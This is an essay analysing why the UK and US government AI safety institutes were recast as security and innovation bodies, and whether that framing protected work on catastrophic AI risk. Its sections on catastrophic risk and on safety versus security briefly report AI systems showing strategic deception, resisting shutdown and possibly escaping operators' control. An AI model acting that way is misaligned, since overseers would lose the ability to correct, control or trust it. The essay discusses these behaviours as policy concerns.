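# National-security framing as a survival strategy for work on catastrophic AI risk

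## What was recast as national security, and when?

National-security framing means presenting AI risks as threats to the state from attackers, weapons or rival powers, rather than as a matter of public safety or individual rights. In 2025 the British and American governments adopted this framing for the public bodies that test the most capable AI models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June and was told to look for capabilities that endanger national security.

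International relations scholars use a related term, securitization, for cases in which political actors convince an audience that an issue is an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Framing is the attempt to convince them, whether or not it succeeds.

The renamings divided people who worry about AI disasters. Some argue that the language of security allowed the work to continue under governments with little patience for "safety", and that it gave researchers access to the intelligence agencies. Others argue that it brought secrecy, weakened public accountability, intensified the race with China, and directed testing at foreign models instead of domestic ones.

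### What a government AI institute does

An AI institute of this kind is a technical office inside government. Its staff evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model hacking tasks, ask it the chemistry questions that a weapon-maker would need answered, or spend days trying to get past its refusals. When a developer provides a model for these tests before releasing it, this is called pre-deployment testing. The British and American institutes jointly carried out one such test while both still had "safety" in their names, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute.

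Institutes also work on the tests themselves. In November 2026 NIST published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is roughly how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the draft until the following February. Uplift is harder to measure than knowledge, and a model that answers every question in a chemistry exam may still add little to what a determined person could find in a library.

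Access to unreleased models usually rests on voluntary agreements. Before the US institute was renamed, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to work with it on safety evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. But an institute can test open-weight models without asking the developer, because anyone can download their trained parameters. The renamed US centre did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, according to NIST's list of recent work.

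Neither institute can block the release of a new model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the American centre's duties: writing guidelines, signing voluntary agreements, leading unclassified evaluations, coordinating with other agencies and representing US interests abroad. Both institutes can tell developers about weaknesses in time to fix them, and warn ministers and agencies that have powers of their own. Their influence therefore depends on who gives them access and who listens to them, so a change of name and patron could matter more for them than for a regulator with legal powers.

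### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties or irreversible loss of human control. It can come from misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon. It can also come from loss of control, when AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

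Everyday harms are a separate category. A hiring tool that marks down women, or a chatbot that spreads false claims about a vaccine, may harm many people without causing mass deaths or anything humans can't correct. In 2023, UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute* described the British institute's initial scope as ranging from social harms, bias and misinformation to the danger of humans losing control of the technology.

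Peter Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, redefined that scope in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days after he announced the new name. He put chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of the institute's work, and left bias and freedom of speech to other programmes in his department. Near the end he added that ministers must also consider risks from "the models themselves", and cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

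Kyle's list includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are grave crimes but not catastrophes in the sense defined above. So the British change removed bias from the scope and added crime. The catastrophic risks stayed, with misuse at the start of the letter and loss of control at the end.

### Safety and security

Safety means preventing harm from any source, while security means defending against an adversary. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day of the British announcement. The paper illustrates the difference with air travel, where aviation safety deals with machines that may be faulty and airport security deals with people who may attack. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, including in writing about AI, so an English translator has to choose which one the writer meant.

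Many AI risks concern both safety and security. If a terrorist group might ask a model to help it make a nerve agent, an official concerned with safety wants to prevent the deaths and an official concerned with security wants to stop the group, but both need to test whether the model gives useful help. If an AI system that runs a city's water supply misreads its sensors and lets untreated water through, that is a failure of safety but not, in the ordinary sense of the word, of security, because nobody attacked anything.

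Loss of control is harder to place. On a strict reading it belongs with the water supply, since there is no human enemy. But a system that deceives its operators or resists being shut down behaves in some ways like an adversary, and an official who wanted to keep the subject within a security body could treat the system itself as the threat. The Center for AI Policy classed loss of control as a safety issue. It noted that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, and compared a policy that addresses only misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring the aeroplane's condition. It read the new British scope as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator. Kyle's later letter includes a passage on the models themselves, so the scope was somewhat broader on paper.

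### The names and their dates

| Date | United Kingdom | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | |
| 3 June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

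The British and American AI safety institutes both date from the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reported the two announcements together. The British institute was an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, made permanent. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the institute on 26 October 2023. It opened on 2 November under the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth.

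The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities, according to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Britain thus began by separating the testing of AI from its promotion.

Even at that stage, the language of great-power rivalry was in use. The ministerial foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding policy paper, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The phrase originally referred to American shock at a Soviet satellite, but the foreword applied it to humanity's surprise at a technology of its own making, and so to a common danger rather than a rival's lead.

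Kyle announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy leaders. A few days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, US vice president JD Vance had told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios quoted the remark alongside its report of the British plans. The new name came with a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation.

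Yet Kyle and Hogarth both played down the break. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 scope, which included bias and misinformation. It is more plausible as a description of his team's main effort, which went into what the release called serious risks to the public.

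In March 2024, under President Biden, the US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a programme to reduce the risks of models and mark AI-generated content so that people could recognise it. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced CAISI on 3 June 2025, in a statement that also attacked earlier regulation. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned the centre evaluations of capabilities "that may pose risks to national security", along with assessments of rival countries' systems. It also made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government, which put testing closer to industry promotion than the British had in 2023.

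Britain added "security" to the name of its AI institute and told the public that the work would continue as before. The United States replaced "safety" with "innovation" in its institute's name and added national security to the institute's official duties.

The American centre's third name has a different origin, an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires the executive branch to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the change applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing rules, contracts and grants. SI has the same legal meaning that AI already had in American law. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days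 to draft a new definition for Congress.

The switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" had little to do with national security. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The official reason, given on the US Department of Commerce's web page *Super Intelligence*, is that the new term better captures the technology's promise. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) traces the change to worry in Washington and Silicon Valley about a public backlash against AI and data centres. In a YouGov poll it cites, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

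NIST was using the name CAISSI by 24 November 2026, eight weeks after the order. Its current list of the centre's duties matches the one from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of references to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The new term can mislead readers who know the older usage, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, while American government documents since the order also use "SI" for ordinary AI systems.

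### Continuity or change of purpose

Two early reactions to the renamings illustrate the disagreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed CAISI. Its release by Chris MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, referred to the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. AI Now, a research institute critical of the large AI companies, saw a change of purpose in the British case. It took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and security, and warned that such systems carry security risks themselves because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

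These positions are less opposed than they look. A testing body can keep its staff and methods, which is MacKenzie's point, while the people it serves and their uses of its results change, which is AI Now's concern.

A before-and-after comparison also can't show by itself what the security framing changed. If an institute still tests for biological weapons in 2026, the framing helped only to the extent that the work would otherwise have shrunk or stopped. The same reasoning applies to what was lost. Britain dropped bias from the institute's remit on the day it adopted the new name, but a government that wanted a narrower institute could have dropped bias under the old name.

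## Why would a security frame be expected to protect this work?

Supporters and critics have each stated parts of the case for a security frame. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Governments that distrust "safety" will still pay for security.
2. Some catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, are security risks in the ordinary sense of the word.
3. Security agencies have knowledge and legal access that civilian testers lack.
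4. The staff, tools and contacts that an institute builds up for these risks can later serve work on other catastrophic risks.

Therefore a security label keeps the work going under an unsympathetic government, and leaves people in place who can widen it again later.

### Who makes each claim

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, a critic of the strategy, gave the clearest statement of the first premise in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025). He suggested that safety advocates were looking for a message that would appeal to the Trump administration. He saw very little Republican interest in regulating a commercial technology, but possibly much more in making a strategic capability safe and reliable. The Center for AI Policy offered a reason for the distrust: some people had come to think "AI safety" included emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United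 States.

Neither of them claimed that funding would follow, so "will still pay" is a reconstruction. Leicht even argued that both federal funds and enthusiasm for government involvement were scarce. But he was thinking of nationalised AI projects and government data centres, which cost far more than a testing office.

British ministers made the second premise official when they put weapons and cyberattacks at the centre of the renamed institute's work. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) go further and list loss of control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons as global threats that also inherently affect individual states. If that is enough to make something a security issue, work on loss of control already qualifies. I doubt officials would accept so loose a test, because a financial crash also harms states but is usually handled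 by finance ministries.

The third premise is also partly a reconstruction. In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Mark Say quoted Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, describing a "deepening partnership with the national security community" as part of the next stage of tackling serious risks. Hogarth did not say what the partners knew that his own team didn't, but it is easy to guess. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, a tester needs someone who knows what does work, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Leicht gave a related warning that once AI becomes a security matter, a government can tell outside experts that they have no insight into its actual, secret capabilities.

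The fourth premise is a reconstruction and has the least support of the four. The closest published argument comes from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who suggest that national security measures can be a stepping stone to international ones, because a state can mobilise its own agencies more easily than it can launch a multilateral effort. They point out that states first dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. But the strategy needs an office to move from one risk to another, and their example shows only states moving from national to international action on the same risk.

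Some people have brought their concerns about catastrophic AI risk into security institutions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Jason Matheny, who researched existential risk at Oxford and also worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US president and Congress. His example doesn't show that such people can use the institution's time and equipment for their wider concerns. Some equipment would be useful for both kinds of work. A test environment in which a model tries to break into computers helps researchers study both criminals who use AI and AI systems that might escape their operators' control, but a bank of questions about toxins doesn't help with the second.

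The first two premises are enough to protect tests for weapons and cyberattacks. If the fourth is false, the strategy could protect those tests without helping the rest of the field.

### How securitization works

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of international relations, set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how people come to treat an issue as a security matter, which is a separate question from how dangerous it is.

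The process begins with a speaker, usually someone who holds office. Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* compares calling something a security problem to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. A state representative who uses the word "security" claims a special right to do whatever is necessary to stop the threat.

The speaker then names something whose survival is in danger, which theorists call the referent object. It is most often the state, but it can also be a society or humanity as a whole.

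Next, an audience has to accept the claim. The audience might be a parliament, a finance ministry, an allied government or the public. Without its acceptance, the claim is only an attempt, which the theory calls a securitizing move.

If the audience accepts that something is a threat, exceptional measures become legitimate. The government may keep information secret, skip its usual procedures or suspend rules that would otherwise bind it. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, describes securitization theory as partly about how collective acceptance of a threat makes a particular policy possible.

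The British renaming fits the early steps of the theory well. Kyle, as technology secretary, was the speaker, and he named "our institutions, democratic values and way of life" as the things under attack. The theory calls this a securitizing move. But the last step was missing. Kyle asked for almost no exceptional measures, and developers remained free to refuse the institute access and to release whatever they liked.

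That may suit the strategy, because an institute that wants to survive doesn't need emergency powers and only needs the audience to accept the security claim enough to keep funding it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a milder, risk-based form of securitization that would fit such a case. It focuses on conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins, whereas the threat-based form names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures. They coded the language of 25 American documents and statements from government, technical experts and the press. In a 2019 report by the NSCAI, militarization accounted for 10.67% of the codings and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Both documents treated AI as a national security concern, so the label alone doesn't determine which form a government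 adopts. These are counts of vocabulary and can't establish what either document caused.

### Why the theory's authors preferred ordinary politics

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally wanted issues to move out of emergency mode and back into normal political bargaining, a shift they called desecuritization. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, recounts that this was their preferred "long-range option", and E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes their view that it is preferable "in the abstract".

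The preference came out of the Cold War. Governments in Eastern Europe could label almost any demand for change a threat to the state and suppress it. Wæver studied how reformers and Western governments could bring about change without provoking that response. He concluded that the state and its elites have the final say over what counts as a security problem, and can use the label to take control of an issue. He wrote that better conditions in Eastern Europe would depend on "less security, more politics".

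He applied the same reasoning to the environment, which is a closer parallel to AI. Campaigners in the late 1980s had begun to speak of "environmental security" in the hope of getting urgent action. Wæver granted that the phrase dramatised the problem effectively, and quoted Buzan on the "enormous power" of national security to mobilise people. He still advised against it, drawing on several other scholars:

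- Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas security policy deals with opponents who intend to impose their will.
- Security language suggests that the state should provide the defence, through centralised and perhaps military bodies that may be poorly suited to the problem.
- It encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", and so to overlook what their own country contributes to the damage.

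These objections all apply to AI. An AI system may go out of control without anyone intending it. The agencies best at catching spies may not be the best at finding faults in software. And a government that looks for danger abroad may pay less attention to the models its own companies build. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, similarly argued that us-versus-them language about competition between the United States and China wins government support but also gives China a reason to race.

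The theory predicts more secrecy and more executive discretion. Hansen notes that securitization implies a right to keep information from the public, and that people who would have wanted to reverse a security policy may never learn enough to object to it. Researchers who offer ministers a security argument for testing AI also don't control how ministers use it afterwards, and a minister who can add a risk to the list on security grounds can also use those grounds to remove one.

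AI companies can use the security argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American companies adopted national security language in their submissions on the federal AI Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, told the government that open markets and policies that favour "technological dynamism" would best serve national security. According to the paper, policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A testing institute that adopts this language therefore competes with much richer organisations to define what security requires.

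In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the harsher charge that companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and existential risk to take over decisions about how much danger is acceptable. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticise the military's rushed adoption of AI, which a public testing body need not support. But someone would still have to decide, for such a body, how much help with a weapon is too much for an AI model to give.

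None of this rules out security language. In a later passage that Hansen quotes, Wæver wrote that some dangers were worrying enough that a responsible person would securitize them "in order to block the worst". Someone who expects AI to cause mass deaths within a few years could accept the whole theory and claim that exception.

Hansen also describes how a security policy can become so routine that nobody needs to argue for it any more. A supporter of the strategy would hope for this, since the work's funding could then survive changes of government. But the policy and its secrecy would also become hard to undo, and Leicht listed irreversibility among his main objections.

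### Relabelling, narrowing and transfer

People who argue about the security frame often have different policies in mind.

Relabelling means that the institute changes its name and public justification while its staff carry on as before, which is what Kyle promised. The Center for AI Policy told American policymakers that copying the British name would be fine, provided their institute continued to study technical faults as well as misuse. Relabelling is easy, but it may not last, because a government that pays for security will eventually ask for security results.

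Narrowing means dropping the parts of the work that don't fit. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, thought Britain was doing this. He told Say that Britain's AI Security Institute might now focus on "a far narrower set of concerns", and objected in particular to the removal of bias from its work. Whether narrowing is a failure depends on what is dropped. If the institute stops studying bias, people who work on discrimination lose a public body that was supposed to help, but someone who cares only about catastrophes loses little and may even welcome the extra staff time. If it stops studying loss of control, the strategy has failed, because it was meant to protect that work.

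Transfer means handing the work to intelligence or defence agencies. Leicht similarly defines securitization as any shift of AI capabilities, or of decisions about them, from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world. Besides irreversibility, he warned of weaker democratic oversight, a higher risk of conflict, damage to a successful American industry and new safety risks from racing. Most of these harms and risks depend on security agencies taking charge, so they count heavily against transfer and much less against merely describing the work in security terms. Leicht did think that using security language could lead to transfer. In his account, organisations adopt it because they expect the government to move that way, and by doing so they help bring the move about.

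Britain combined all three to some degree, though its defence partner did not take control of the institute.

### What the experiments and polls say

An ideal experiment would describe the same testing institute to officials under a "safety" name and a "security" name and ask whether they would fund it. The closest published studies tested other things, mostly on the general public.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared messages about AI risk in an online survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly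 well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This somewhat supports the first premise, since a Republican administration has reason to care about those voters. But the method only ranks messages against each other. It does not estimate how many people a message would persuade, and it does not address funding for an institute.

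For *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They varied whether the email told a story or gave expert information, and whether it emphasised technological competition or ethical implications. They measured engagement by clicks on further resources and sign-ups for a webinar. Stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did. Technological competition is related to the security frame, but it is about winning a lead and has little to do with preventing an attack. Clicks and sign-ups are also weak evidence of how legislators would vote on a budget.

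The remaining experiments concern relations with China. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers first told all the participants, who were Americans, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They then assigned them to read a nationalist article about staying ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, a similar warning that appealed to common humanity, or, in the control group, no article. The design can compare different responses to a race, but every group, including the control group, had already heard the security frame.

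*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot with only 42 participants, reports that people put the chance of the two countries agreeing on a robust pause in AI development at 13% without a story about an AI-driven conflict and 19% with it. For a joint international research project, the figures were 13% and 20%. With so few people, differences of this size could easily be chance.

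Opinion polls are more informative about the first premise, and they suggest that the public doesn't share the distrust of "safety". In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that registered voters also favoured rules when pollsters named losing the lead in AI as a possible consequence. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters chose mandatory "safety and security standards" over every alternative. That wording combines the two terms, so we can't tell from the poll which one people liked.

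The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policies whose features varied. Respondents preferred safety to innovation, and international to national regulation. The preference for international regulation was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. A national-security frame thus conflicts with public preferences on military AI, where it would seem most natural.

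The strategy therefore has to win over a small group of officials and politicians. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public doesn't rank highly, and that AI ranked low in their surveys. They conclude that campaigners should make the issue matter to voters by talking about jobs and children, but a supporter of the security frame could take the same findings as a reason to speak the officials' language.

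### What would count as evidence

If a security frame protects this work, the benefits should show in what the institutes can do, including on risks other than weapons and cyberattacks. The argument could be wrong because the label made no difference, or because it changed the work it was meant to protect.

| Subject | If the argument is right | If it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political support | Testing keeps its money and staff while the same government cuts similar work under a "safety" label | Both shrink together, or both survive |
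| Access | Testers obtain information or models that they could not get before | Partnerships add duties and publicity but little knowledge |
| Loss of control | Research continues or grows inside the security body | Research shrinks to cases with a human attacker |
| Secrecy | Officials withhold dangerous details and publish methods and conclusions | Outsiders can no longer check the findings |
| Choice of models | Testers examine domestic models as closely as foreign ones | Attention moves to the models of rival countries |

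A growing budget would be weak evidence by itself that the security frame protects this work, because governments might have spent more on testing increasingly capable models under any name. The evidence would be stronger if an official with power over the budget gave security as the reason for sparing an institute, or if a government closed a "safety" programme and kept a "security" one that did much the same work.

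## Did the security frame preserve political support?

Both institutes survived, but only the British one grew. The American centre kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks. Congress gave it $10 million a year before and after the renaming, and in 2026 it lost two directors in four months. The security frame probably influenced which tests the centre kept. The evidence that the frame saved it from closure is weaker, because the risk of closure peaked three months before Lutnick announced the new name.

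### The threatened cuts of early 2025

In February 2025 the US institute looked close to collapse. Its director had left, and its staff were missing from the Paris AI summit. On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, and described the institute as "gutted". But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that officials had not settled the scope of the dismissals and that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". The plan covered probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff probably fell into that group. On 20 February Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for".

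That forecast was wrong. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, and Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff. Axios gave no reason for the drop from 497, but it mentioned that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had recalled some dismissed federal employees after realising their work was critical.

Someone may have made a security argument for the institute in private. That would have been easy, because the institute already worked on national security under its old name. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group the institute set up to test models for national security risks, with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. But a security rationale was evidently not enough to protect an office from this round of cuts. Of the 73 people dismissed, 42 worked on the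 CHIPS programme, which subsidises American semiconductor production and also had a strong national security case, since it was meant to make the country less dependent on Asian factories.

### What Lutnick kept and what he attacked

Lutnick's June 2025 statement is the best evidence that the security frame preserved political support, although he used part of it to attack the use of national security as an excuse. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", he complained, adding that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. In the next sentence he promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

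The two statements fit together if Lutnick objected to security as a reason for restricting companies but accepted it as a reason for testing their models. The US Department of Commerce told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are the risks with the plainest security case. Lutnick disliked his predecessors' approach and was free to rewrite the office's duties, but he kept the weapons tests while dropping the word "safety". Supporters of the security frame would have predicted roughly this. They would also have to accept that the frame protected only the tests, since Lutnick rejected security as a reason for rules.

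He also told the centre to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In a second piece a month later, Carvao described the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

### American money and leadership

The centre's basic funding has hardly changed since a government hostile to "safety" took office and the centre received a security mandate. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute under the "safety" name, while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked for another $10 million but didn't get it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre also received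 $10 million in each of the next two fiscal years.

Congress did more than the administration to protect NIST, the centre's parent agency. MeriTalk reported that the administration requested a $325 million cut to NIST for fiscal 2026, but a House appropriations panel rejected it in favour of an increase. The final deal gave NIST $1.85 billion. The wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million for the centre, about half a per cent of NIST's budget.

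In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including AI safety groups, the software company Workday and a software trade association, asked House appropriators to increase the centre's funding. They argued mostly from competitiveness, technological leadership and public trust, and mentioned security only once, in a list of NIST's work on AI.

The same month, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days as the centre's new director. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department decided "to go in another direction" while Burns was still being brought on board, and chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House stepped in to remove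 Burns, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic.

Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". If Transformer is right about the motive, the language of national security is part of why the centre lost a director with rare technical experience.

Fall resigned in July after three months, as SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

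### Britain's budget and staff

Britain's institute did much better, but it also faced an easier test. The Labour government had already kept it for seven months with "safety" in its name before renaming it in February 2025, and nobody in office was threatening to close it.

The institute was growing before the change. An undated description from its time as the Safety Institute, reposted by GrantForward, lists more than 30 technical staff, £100 million in initial funding and plans to expand rapidly. The AI Security Institute now lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million per financial year.

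Four months after the renaming, the government's Spending Review set aside £240 million for the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* shows that the money was part of a £2 billion AI package, which also funded a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and provided up to £500 million for a new unit to support British AI companies. With that much money going to AI, the institute might have done well even if it had kept "safety" in its name.

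In October 2026 the institute received another £120 million, equal to nearly two years of its existing budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the money under "AI Security", next to new spending on biological and cyber defence. The Treasury argued that the economy would gain from AI only if the country could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". A finance ministry thus gave security as its reason for funding AI testing, which is about the most direct evidence for the frame that one could expect.

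But the money came 20 months after the renaming, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Such incidents would have helped a safety institute ask for money too. Kyle had already pointed in February 2025 to a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Ministers were responding to better models as well as changing their vocabulary.

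The institute also survived a change of prime minister. Andy Burnham's new government abolished the science department in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which on paper brought it closer to the prime minister. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* quotes one peer, Lionel Tarassenko, who feared a year of disruption, or "three generations of frontier AI models".

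Its leadership has not been entirely stable either. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025 and still held that title in May 2026. In September 2026 the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time post. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances and gives her a continuing role, so her case is very different from Burns's.

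| | Under the "safety" name | After the renaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US funding | Up to $10m a year, plus a one-time technology-fund award | $10m a year, plus a $10m technology-fund loan over two years |
| UK funding | £100m in initial funding | £66m a year, with another £120m announced in October 2026 |
| UK technical staff | More than 30 | More than 100 |

Published comparisons of the two budgets vary widely. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. Transformer had earlier given Britain almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, but it counted half of the technology-fund loan, which raised the American figure to about $15 million. Both funding ratios are roughly consistent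 with a British annual budget of £66 million, or about $89 million at October's exchange rate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, compares £360 million for Britain with $10 million for the United States. That exaggerates the gap, because the British figure covers more than five years of funding and the American figure covers one.

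The gap also existed before either government changed the name, so the word "security" in the British name can't explain most of it.

### Three explanations for the American centre's survival

At least two things besides the security frame could explain why CAISI still exists. One is the shock of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model able to find serious software flaws at scale. The other is that AI companies wanted a single point of contact in the federal government.

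Mythos came too late to explain the centre's survival up to 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave only about 40 organisations access because of its hacking ability. By then the centre had come through the dismissals in March 2025, the renaming in June 2025 and the 2026 budget deal in January. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* shows that by late 2025 the centre was looking for AI experts to help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan.

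Mythos explains the revival of interest much better. The Institute for Progress recounts that the White House hastily set up a task force and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. By May the centre had signed testing agreements with three more companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed ahead of guardrails. In July Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". Mythos does not explain why so little followed. The centre still lost two directors, and its allocation stayed at $10 million a year.

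The companies' interest fits the events of June 2025 better. The statement that renamed the centre also made it the industry's main federal contact, and MacKenzie gave industry groups part of the credit for its survival. Companies have a motive to support the centre, because they would probably rather explain a new model once, to engineers who understand it, than several times to agencies that can punish them. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

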